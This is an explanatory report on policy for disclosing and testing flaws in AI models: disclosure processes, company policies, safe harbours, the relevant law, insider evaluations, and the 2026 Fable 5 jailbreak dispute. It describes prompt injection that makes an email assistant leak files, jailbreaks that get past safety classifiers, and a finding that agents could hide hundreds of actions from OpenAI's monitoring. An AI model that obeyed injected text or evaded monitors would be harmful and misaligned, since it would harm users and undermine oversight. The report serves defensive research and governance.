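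Companies' published policies on reporting flaws have lagged behind research. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company stated that it would accept reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The policies also don't cover much of the harm that reaches the news. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the publicly reported incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to the companies they studied, but only 5% of those companies accepted reports about such problems. The incident figures come largely from press coverage, which probably overstates visible harms compared with less visible data thefts.

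### Deciding whether the behaviour is a flaw

In software, a vulnerability is a weakness that attackers can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Developers share that definition, though they may argue about a particular case. Each accepted flaw has a number in a public catalogue called CVE.

The definition is harder to apply to a system that everyone expects to make mistakes. Cattell and colleagues use the example of a spam filter. A report that it missed one message is almost useless, and even thousands of missed messages may only require more training data, but a simple method for getting any message past the filter is worth reporting. Some errors, however, are unacceptable even if they happen only once.

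Two early cases show how unclear it was which flaws in machine learning systems should receive a CVE number. A method of copying the model behind Proofpoint's email filter received one. A method of getting malicious programs past Cylance's detector received only a warning note from CERT, although it sounds at least as useful to a criminal.

Cattell and colleagues propose a different test, which they call Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. The developer would have to state both in an extended model card, a public document describing the system. The intent says what the system is for, with measurable promises where possible. The scope gives its limits, including known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within a year. The maker of a malware detector, for example, might promise to flag no more than one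 harmless program in 1,000, but warn that attackers can hide malicious code by compressing it. The process would then run as follows:

1. The finder submits inputs and outputs that appear to break the promises in the card.
2. The developer checks whether the examples support the claim, and then whether the behaviour really falls outside the card.
3. If the developer rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel.
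4. The panel can ask for the developer's own data, for instance to check whether the finder picked unrepresentative examples, and can settle the dispute without making those data public.
5. If the report is accepted, the system keeps the examples and reruns them on later versions of the model.

The panel is the most useful part. If a software vendor rejects a report, the finder can publish it and let others repeat the attack. But with a closed model, the developer may be the only party able to check a claim about error rates, so the public would have to trust either the finder or the developer.

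The weakness is that developers write their own cards. If the card for the email assistant states that it never sends files without permission, three leaks in 50 trials are enough to establish a flaw. If the card states that the assistant may obey instructions in web pages, the company can reject the report. Cattell and colleagues suggest adding popular uses to a card's scope even if the developer had not planned for them, but this would not help against a developer that lists a known weakness and doesn't fix it. Customers could at least read the warning before giving the assistant access to their files.

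Cattell and colleagues planned to try the process at DEF CON 32, a 2024 hacker conference, with real companies responding to reports and independent experts settling disputes. Their paper describes only the plan, so it shows that the idea is coherent but not that companies will accept such rulings. Accepted flaws would still need a severity rating, and some companies, including Microsoft, have written their own scales for this.

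### Fixing a flaw and testing the fix

A programmer can often remove a software flaw by changing a few lines of code. The makers of the email assistant could retrain the model, filter the web pages it reads, or make the assistant ask the user before it sends a file. Asking the user doesn't fix the weakness in the model, but it may protect users best if they read the question before they click "yes".

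Sometimes the developer can only tell people about the risk. Lent and colleagues give the example of LAION-5B, a huge image dataset used to train models. Researchers found child sexual abuse material in it, and its creators took it offline. Developers who had already trained models on it then had to choose between expensive retraining and accepting that their models might produce illegal images.

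If the assistant's makers add a filter and the researcher then runs the attack another 50 times without a leak, the filter may still have no effect. The Wilson interval for 0 leaks in 50 trials runs from zero to about 7%, which overlaps the original range of 2% to 16%. If the true leak rate was 2% and the filter does nothing, the chance of seeing no leaks in 50 trials is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

A more demanding test starts from the rate that the developer wants to rule out. If the assistant still leaks 1% of the time, the chance of n clean trials in a row is 0.99ⁿ. This drops below 5% at n = 299, so about 300 clean trials are needed to put the rate below 1% with 95% confidence. To put it below 0.1% takes about 3,000. (The Wilson interval is slightly stricter, because it allows for error in both directions, and would require about 380 trials for the 1% limit.)

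Whether a 1% success rate is low enough depends on how often the attacker can try. An attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If 10,000 people visit the web page with their assistants switched on, about 100 of them lose their files.

These figures assume that the trials are independent and use the original attack. A filter that recognises the exact wording of the hidden instruction would pass 3,000 trials but fail once the attacker rephrased the instruction. OpenAI's block on the repeated-word prompt had a similar weakness, because it left the memorised text in the model. A good retest therefore includes new wordings of the attack, preferably from someone who knows what the developer changed.

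Even after a model passes the test, the flaw may return in a later version, so Cattell and colleagues want developers to keep the examples from every accepted report and rerun them periodically. Running 300 trials for each old flaw could become expensive for a company that updates its model every few weeks, but automated tests make it feasible.

### When to publish

Software vendors usually want some time between releasing a patch and publishing details of the flaw, so that customers can install the patch. A company that hosts its own model doesn't need this delay. If a model can be downloaded, some people will keep using old copies however long the delay is.

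Lent and colleagues advise researchers to contact the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publishing and to say in the paper that they did so. For downloadable models, they recommend a best effort, such as emailing the authors or posting on the site that hosts the model. A public post reveals the flaw, so a private message is safer when the flaw is dangerous. The waiting period achieves less for these models. It gives the developer time to prepare advice, but only publication can reach unknown people running old copies, and it also informs attackers.

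The security company Rapid7 reported that attackers had used more than half of the widely exploited flaws it studied within a day of disclosure. Lent and colleagues cite this finding but still want researchers to release code where appropriate, because criminals will find the time to rebuild an attack and busy defenders may not.

Few researchers in this field seem to follow the advice to notify developers before publishing. Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers, published between 2019 and 2024, on attacks on language models and defences against them. None reported coordinated disclosure. Forty-one did not discuss ethics, and 36% came without usable code.

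None of the sampled papers mentioned warning a company, but most dealt with models that anyone can download, many of them old, such as Google's BERT. It was often unclear whom to warn or what the recipient could have done, which makes the finding less alarming. Some authors may also have warned a company without mentioning it. But papers on newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, didn't mention a warning either, even though there was an obvious company to contact. The sample did not include the model-stealing paper by Carlini's group, which Lent and colleagues hold up as a good example.

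### What laboratories ask of others and promise in return

The large laboratories now send reports of flaws as well as receive them, because their models have become good at finding mistakes in other people's software. Each laboratory therefore has rules for both.

| Company | What it asks of people who find flaws in its systems | What it says it will do with flaws in others' software |
|---|---|---|
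| Anthropic | Tell nobody else about the flaw until Anthropic gives written notice | Aim to publish after 90 days or once a patch is out, whichever comes first |
| OpenAI | Keep the details private while OpenAI works on a fix | Usually publish only with the vendor's consent, with no fixed deadline |

Anthropic's policy for flaws that Claude discovers adjusts the 90-day disclosure period in some cases. A developer who is making progress can have another 14 days. If attackers are already exploiting a critical flaw, the target falls to 7 days. If the developer doesn't reply within 30 days, Anthropic aims to take the matter to an outside coordinator. It generally waits 45 days after a patch comes out before publishing full technical details.

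Anthropic sets a deadline for other developers but none for itself. In its policy for finders, it says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. It also promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and never to stop anyone from reporting similar flaws to other companies. But a finder who waits for written notice has no date after which they are free to publish, and one who publishes without it may no longer be covered by Anthropic's promise not to take legal action.

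Anthropic's disclosure policy covers ordinary technical flaws in its websites and applications, for which 90 days is a common standard. It excludes adversarial testing of the models, so the argument that flaws in models take longer to fix than flaws in software would not apply. Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks at a separate email address, and it is unclear whether someone who finds one must also wait for permission to publish.

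OpenAI is more even-handed, setting no firm date for disclosing flaws in its own products or in other companies'. While it works on a fix, OpenAI asks people who report flaws in its products not to publicise the details and promises to keep their reports confidential. For flaws in other companies' products, its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) allows publication without the vendor's consent if, for example, attackers are using the flaw or OpenAI judges that the vendor has not acted diligently.

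OpenAI wrote in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) that it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which developers might need longer to fix. Giving them that time is considerate towards volunteers who maintain free software, but it gives up the threat of publication that enforces Project Zero's 90-day deadline.

Both companies wrote their outbound policies for flaws in software, and neither policy mentions jailbreaks of a competitor's model. If an Anthropic employee finds a way to make ChatGPT give dangerous advice, it is unclear whether the 90 days apply. Google DeepMind reportedly blocked publication of this kind of finding for fear of looking hostile.

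### What companies had adopted by late 2026

The clearest change has been in the kinds of reports companies accept. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI launched a Safety Bug Bounty on 26 March 2026 to run alongside an older programme that had rewarded reports of 409 security flaws since April 2023. The new programme accepts reports of serious abuse and safety risks even if they don't count as security vulnerabilities. Longpre and Appel had asked companies to widen their programmes in this way, though OpenAI may have acted for other reasons.

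OpenAI's list of problems includes an attacker's text that "reliably" hijacks someone else's AI agent, which is close to the email example. A finder would need to measure the success rate to show that an attack is reliable, and whether 6% would count depends on OpenAI's detailed rules.

Anthropic has a form with a narrower scope, for reporting universal jailbreaks that draw out information related to biological threats. A report to either company's programme reaches only that company, so a person who finds a flaw that affects several developers' models still has to report it several times.

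Developers have for some time discussed telling each other about flaws in their models. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for a process through which model developers would share significant risks and ways to reduce them. Such a process would suit flaws that transfer between models, since a company that receives a jailbreak report can test the jailbreak on rivals' models and warn them if it works. The company would have to trust those rivals not to use the information for publicity.

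Anthropic has since had to set sharing rules for ordinary software flaws. It gave its Mythos model to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, who at first had to keep their findings confidential. According to Tech Brew, the partners had requested this, and Anthropic later changed the agreements so that important information could be shared more widely. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* adds that financial regulators had privately pressed for wider access. Regulators and other companies can respond to a software flaw by installing a patch or switching something off. They would have less use for news of a jailbreak in a model they don't control, but it would be just as useful to anyone who leaked it.

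Disclosing software flaws on this scale also takes a lot of work. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Many of the reports were recent, so this is not a final repair rate. Its models had found nearly 38,000 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those as real. Finding flaws had become easy, but checking and fixing them still took people's time, and a coordination centre for AI flaws could face the same delays.

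Anthropic has apparently also had difficulty meeting its own deadlines. About three weeks after it launched its public list of findings, the security company VulnCheck counted ten that Anthropic had not revealed after more than 90 days. Anthropic describes the 90 days as an aim and allows itself exceptions, so the delays did not necessarily breach its policy, but outsiders could not tell which exception applied.

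Outsiders could at least see that the ten findings existed, because Anthropic publishes a hash of each one before it releases the details. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a text. It is impractical to recover the text from the code, but anyone who later receives the text can recalculate the code and check that it matches. A university researcher could use the same method for a jailbreak, publishing the hash on the day of the discovery and the attack months later. The researcher could then prove who found it first, and would have one less reason to publish before the developers were ready.

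## Who is allowed to test a deployed model, and on what terms

Looking for flaws in a deployed model often breaks the developer's rules. Users of a hosted model must accept terms of service, which commonly forbid attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The developer can also close a researcher's account, which may end a study halfway through or prevent the researcher from checking whether a fix works.

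In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who expose flaws. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that researchers had lost their accounts in many cases. Some also feared that a company they offended would not hire them later. Companies gave explicit permission only through selective access programmes, so most researchers had to take the risk or choose another subject.

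### What the law forbids

In the United States, the main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. Researchers worried that breaking a website's terms might count. In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Act. To qualify, researchers must:

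- access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw;
- work in a way designed to avoid harming individuals or the public;
- use what they learn primarily to make that kind of device or service, or its users, safer.

The policy also states that violating an access restriction in a website's terms does not by itself justify a criminal charge. But someone who finds a flaw and then extorts the owner is not acting in good faith, even if they call it research.

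A researcher who made an AI assistant leak files from their own test account would fit the Justice Department policy's description of security research well. The policy less clearly covers someone who tests whether a chatbot gives racist answers, because a racist answer may not be a "security flaw". The policy also restrains only federal prosecutors. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*, it has no effect on civil claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), so a company can still sue.

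Copyright law is a further obstacle. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits people from bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, which include software. The US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions every three years. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for an exemption for "trustworthiness" research on AI. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, such research included tests for biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing outputs.

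The NTIA, a federal agency that the Copyright Office must consult, supported enabling this research, but Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Copyright Office, recommended against the exemption. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted her recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

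Perlmutter's main reason was that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their own platforms, not from section 1201. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* adds that the Librarian saw too little evidence that the law had significantly deterred anyone. In the Federal Register (2024), the Librarian called section 1201 "ill-suited to address fundamental policy issues with new technologies" and urged Congress to take up the subject.

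In the ruling, the Copyright Office clarified that common AI research techniques alone do not violate section 1201, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. The Librarian also renewed, without opposition, an existing exemption for good-faith security research. If Perlmutter was right about the cause, the proposed exemption would have achieved little, because it could not have stopped a company from closing a researcher's account.

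British law is stricter as written. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to knowingly gain unauthorised access to a program or data, and as passed, it included no defence for good-faith research. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise hacking, but the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) protects a small group of testers. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent outside evaluators who follow certain rules. They also agree not to delay publication by more than 30 business days in ordinary cases, which is about six weeks, or half the usual 90-day disclosure window.

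### The 2024 safe harbour proposal

In early 2024 Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and other researchers published a paper and an open letter asking companies to remove these obstacles themselves. They wanted each company to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test its systems in good faith and within stated rules. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), one of whose members co-wrote the letter, listed its main points: the public needs independent evaluation of influential AI systems, companies' policies can deter it, and companies should offer researchers basic protection and fairer access.

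The legal half of the proposal resembles the promise many software companies already make not to sue researchers who avoid harming users and follow the company's disclosure rules. The technical half, which protects researchers' accounts from bans, is harder. A researcher testing a model's safeguards and a criminal looking for a bomb recipe may type the same prompt, so an automatic system that bans one will also ban the other. Under the proposal, an independent body, such as a university, could vet testers in advance, or companies could give banned researchers a proper appeal.

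The promise of legal protection depends on how people behave, so attackers would gain little by falsely claiming to act in good faith. Companies could reasonably worry about such claims, but someone who sold a jailbreak to fraudsters would break the rules and lose the protection.

Protecting testers' accounts from suspension is riskier, since an attacker could obtain dangerous instructions before anyone reviews what they did. Vetting testers in advance reduces that risk, but it excludes skilled people who have no institution to vouch for them. If testers can appeal, the company can suspend accounts first and investigate afterwards. An attacker then gains less, but an honest researcher may lose weeks of work.

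Some existing promises cover only ordinary software flaws. Anthropic's is one of them, so someone who jailbreaks Claude can't safely rely on it.

### HackerOne's standard promise

HackerOne runs programmes through which other organisations receive reports of flaws. In January 2026 it announced a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the new safe harbour built on the Justice Department's policy and on the company's earlier safe harbour for ordinary security research.

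According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, the new version covers tests of a model's behaviour, robustness and unintended outputs, and of ways around its safeguards. It therefore includes jailbreaks, which older promises about security flaws often leave out. HackerOne also says a company should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and should not withdraw the protection retroactively. Without those conditions, a company that disliked a paper could decide after publication that the research had broken its rules.

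However, a company can adopt HackerOne's AI safe harbour without changing the scope of its programme, so it could display the badge and still exclude its chatbot from testing. HackerOne turns on the older safe harbour by default for new programmes, but customers must opt in to the AI version. It lists the UK Ministry of Defence, General Motors, John Deere and the US Postal Service as offering safe harbour in general, so it is unclear who has adopted the AI version.

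A safe harbour also binds only the organisation that offers it. If an email assistant runs on another company's model, a promise from the assistant's maker doesn't stop the model's developer from suing. GitHub, which hosts software projects, addresses part of this problem in its rules for ordinary security research. Before it passes details of a report to another affected company, it gets that company to commit to not taking legal action against the finder. It reveals the finder's identity only with written permission.

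### Permission and control over publication

Researchers can get permission to test a deployed model in three main ways: under a safe harbour, through a bug bounty that pays outsiders for reporting flaws within a stated scope, or by invitation to evaluate a model or a company from the inside.

| Route | Who chooses the tester | What they may test | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | Nobody, if the tester follows the rules | Whatever the company's rules cover, usually public products | Usually the tester, after notifying the company |
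| Bug bounty | Nobody, or the company if the bounty is private | The products and flaws the company lists | Often the company, through confidentiality terms |
| Invited evaluation | The company | Possibly unreleased models, internal code and documents | Whoever the contract names |

Bounties give researchers money and clear permission, but the company decides which flaws they look for. Piao and colleagues found that more disclosure policies excluded jailbreaks than included them, which means many researchers who look for jailbreaks would be working unpaid and perhaps without legal protection.

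Confidentiality terms can prevent researchers from publishing their findings. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. Applicants had to accept a non-disclosure agreement that covered their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. It is reasonable to keep a working jailbreak of that kind private, but the agreement also covered failed attempts, so outsiders had to rely on OpenAI to learn how the safeguards had performed.

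### Testing from inside OpenAI

Invited evaluators can find flaws in systems that other outsiders cannot test. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, the two safety organisations that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, each sent one researcher to OpenAI. They tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, which an outsider with an ordinary account could not have done. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

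OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers, who worked on OpenAI's devices and could not take them off the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. In some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood had been free to disclose such redactions independently, but this time they were not. METR did say that OpenAI had redacted some of its findings, according to The Wall Street Journal.

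OpenAI had less security reason to keep the details private once it had repaired the flaws. It told the two organisations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its deployed safeguards, but they had not verified this. Readers of the summary therefore had to trust OpenAI about the repairs and could not tell whether it had removed details to stop attackers or to avoid embarrassment.

The earlier Hugging Face investigation also had problems with access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, and the evaluators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments.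 They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company gave METR employee-like access that October. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. It wanted evaluators to see that information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

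Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they can publish their assessments without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can remove some kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of its models' architecture.

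UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three levels of access for evaluators. At the lowest, evaluators such as SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval. Only METR is at the highest level so far.

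METR can also describe what kind of information Anthropic removed from a report and say whether it agrees with the decision. It can't reveal the information itself, but if Anthropic cut a finding because it was embarrassing and called it a trade secret, METR could tell the public that it disagreed. The evaluators in the OpenAI pilot had no comparable freedom afterward.

The exclusion for architecture is the most troublesome, because a model's design can affect how dangerous it is. The researchers OpenAI dismissed had raised concerns about new designs that might make models more capable but harder for people to understand or control. An evaluator who saw such a design at Anthropic might have to leave out the details that made it worrying. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters that this kind of overlap between design and safety had led to arguments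 and redactions.

METR spent 11 weeks investigating how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and its report, published on 5 November, shows how much a redaction can remove. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. But thezvi complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and quotes METR as saying that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were missing.

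Readers therefore learned METR's conclusion but could not check an important part of the reasoning. They had been better off earlier in the year, when METR assessed the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that, except where noted, none of the companies had redacted anything else important to its conclusions. The 11-week investigation must have started before the October agreement, so its redactions are not a fair test of the new terms.

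### The next invitation

An evaluator with full control over its text may still write cautiously if it hopes to be invited back. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood said that the risk of deterring developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the Hugging Face report. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. Their statement is good evidence that access can affect what evaluators write, though it doesn't show that they hid a serious flaw.

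Two people told Reuters that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published, although both companies had publicly promised them independence. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in some of the talks appeared to have changed. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, but confirmed that it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators new to working with it. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information.

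Evaluators have tried to agree on terms that companies should not be able to negotiate away. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators must keep full editorial control, that AI companies must not own or govern them, and that their pay must not depend on what they find. It also asks companies to use several evaluators and let them explain where they disagree, which would make it harder for a company to get a favourable result by choosing one friendly organisation.

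In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the forum's detailed independence standard is far too weak. Its employment check misses evaluators who recently worked for the company or are waiting for a job offer from it, he argues, and the standard can't prevent a company from using future access as leverage. He illustrates this with an invented evaluator who writes a favourable report partly because he wants to be invited back. The example shows a gap in the rules but isn't evidence that any real evaluator has behaved this way. Banning job offers during an evaluation and for some time afterwards would close part of the gap. The leverage from future access is harder to remove as long as companies choose their own evaluators.

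Researchers who work under a safe harbour depend less on a company's goodwill because they test models the public can already use. But they can't examine unreleased models or internal monitoring systems, and they can rarely check their findings against the company's records.

### A government study that stayed private

Public bodies also hold results back. In October 2024 a few dozen researchers attacked several AI systems, including Meta's Llama, at a security conference in Virginia. NIST helped organise the exercise with Humane Intelligence, a testing organisation. Over two days the researchers found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, such as by producing misinformation or leaking personal data, according to a 2025 report in *Wired*. They also found weaknesses in NIST's own guidance on how companies should test AI.

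NIST never published its report on the exercise. *Wired*'s sources said it was one of several AI documents the agency withheld for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. Companies had volunteered their systems for the exercise, so the testers had the permission that independent researchers often lack. NIST also had no product to protect, but its decision still kept the report from other developers who might have recognised the same flaws in their own systems.

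## How the severity of a jailbreak is judged: the Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce, which includes NIST, acted on a report of a single jailbreak within about a day, before the people involved had agreed on how serious it was.

The jailbroken model, Fable 5, was the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, with added safeguards against its use for hacking. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. According to The Record, this was the first known use of export controls to pull AI software, rather than chips or other hardware, from public access.

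### How the report reached the government

Researchers at Amazon found the bypass within about two days of the release. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, promptly told the company. Up to this point, it was ordinary coordinated disclosure. But on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Herrera and Nolan base this on two unnamed people familiar with Amazon.

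Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which also relies on unnamed sources, makes the contact sound less accidental. In its account, Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report, and at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning. Officials may have asked for Amazon's feedback on the model, according to an unnamed Politico source cited by Fortune (2026). If they didn't, Amazon took an unfixed flaw to the government on its own initiative, days after the model's release. Amazon says only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share details.

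The later dates are better documented. Anthropic gave the time of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and the dates of the reversal in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, Willison describes a script that queried Fable 5 about once a minute until the model stopped answering.

| Date (US Eastern time) | Event | Basis |
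|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | Anthropic |
| By 11 June | Amazon tells Anthropic about the bypass | Herrera and Nolan, no source named |
| 11 June | Jassy tells White House officials, then Bessent | Herrera and Nolan, two unnamed people |
| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours urging Anthropic to withdraw the model | Axios, unnamed official |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | Axios, unnamed Anthropic source |
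| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The export-control directive arrives | Anthropic |
| 12 June, 9:59 p.m. | Fable 5 stops answering | Willison |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again | Anthropic |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | Anthropic |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | Anthropic |

Anthropic therefore had at most three days to check the report before the order arrived, whereas the usual disclosure window is 90 days. Under American export rules, giving a foreigner inside the United States access to controlled technology counts as an export. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so to comply with the order it had to shut out Americans too.

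Some officials may have been ready to act before they heard from Amazon. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan relay, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. By then, Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China.

### What each side said about the flaw

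David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who used to run the administration's AI policy, publicly made the administration's case on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had broken the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos's unrestricted abilities. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and according to Sacks, Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor, and pointed out that Anthropic itself had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. His account is partly second-hand, since he presented it as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government.

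His argument has some merit even if Amazon's demonstration was modest. The two models differ only in their safeguards, so officials who learn of one bypass can't be sure how serious the next will be. A short pause to find out could have done less harm than a serious attack. But the government gave Anthropic no details of the danger in its letter, which made it hard for the company to know what to fix.

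The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic first responded that the issue was not real and that the company would do nothing. An unnamed source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue.

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said that the technique had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. It called the jailbreak narrow and said that the government had provided only "verbal evidence". It objected to recalling a product over such a finding, arguing that every company's safeguards have similar weaknesses and that the same standard would stop all new releases.

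On 30 June Anthropic disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail missing from the first statement. Anthropic also reported that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code.

Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak was minor also depends on how its safeguards work. A smaller AI system checks each request and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic sets it to block many probably harmless requests too, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls these extra blocked requests a safety margin, and made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Someone who gets one of these requests past the check has bypassed a safeguard but gained little, and Anthropic classified Amazon's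 finding as this kind of bypass.

That claim is harder to accept given a list that Anthropic published in early July, which puts exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should refuse, well outside the margin. Exploit code that many other models can also write is hardly a new threat. But in that case the finding was minor because attackers could get the same result elsewhere, and we can learn little about its severity from the type of request.

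### The expert who read the paper

Anthropic gave Amazon's unpublished paper to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws. She published her assessment in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, on the website of her company, Luta Security. She says she appears to be the only outside expert to have read the paper.

According to Moussouris, the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to inspect the code for security problems but agreed to repair it, and the researchers turned its output into scripts through several manual steps. Moussouris says the scripts tested whether the repairs worked. She considers this the everyday work of defenders and doesn't think it was a bypass.

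She and Anthropic may be describing the same code in different terms. Defenders often test a repair by attempting the attack and checking that it fails, so a defender's test script can also serve as an attacker's demonstration.

Moussouris is well qualified to judge, and she sits on a technical advisory committee of the department that issued the order. But Anthropic, not the government, chose her. She told The Atlantic, in a passage Willison quotes, that Anthropic was not paying her.

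Dozens of other security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they wrote that models of this class are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so. The letter is evidence of what experienced people thought about Fable 5 in general, but it adds little about Amazon's finding, because Moussouris says her colleagues had not read the paper.

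### Why outsiders could not settle it

Without the paper, nobody could check the most important claim, that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic's comparison shows that attackers could have used other models to get the results Amazon got from Fable 5, but it doesn't rule out that Fable 5 could have done more once past its refusal. To find out, researchers would have to try the technique on flaws that weaker models miss. Publicly known flaws are a poor test, because a model's training data may include descriptions of them.

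Outsiders would also need to know how often each model succeeds. Suppose the jailbroken model finds a certain kind of flaw in 90% of attempts and a weaker model finds it in 10%. Both can find it, but an attacker who scans 1,000 programs with that kind of flaw would find about 900 flaws with the first model and 100 with the second. Anthropic named the models that reproduced the result but did not say how often they succeeded or how much help they got.

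Outsiders couldn't check a further allegation. Fortune relays a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Tom's Hardware says Semafor reported a suspicion that such a group had gained access to Mythos, which is a different problem. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in its discussions of the jailbreak. Evidence that real attackers had used the technique would have made the government's urgency much easier to defend.

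Anthropic later trained a new check that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. It said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, had examined the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's summary is accurate, the government's specialists thought highly even of the safeguards that Amazon had bypassed.

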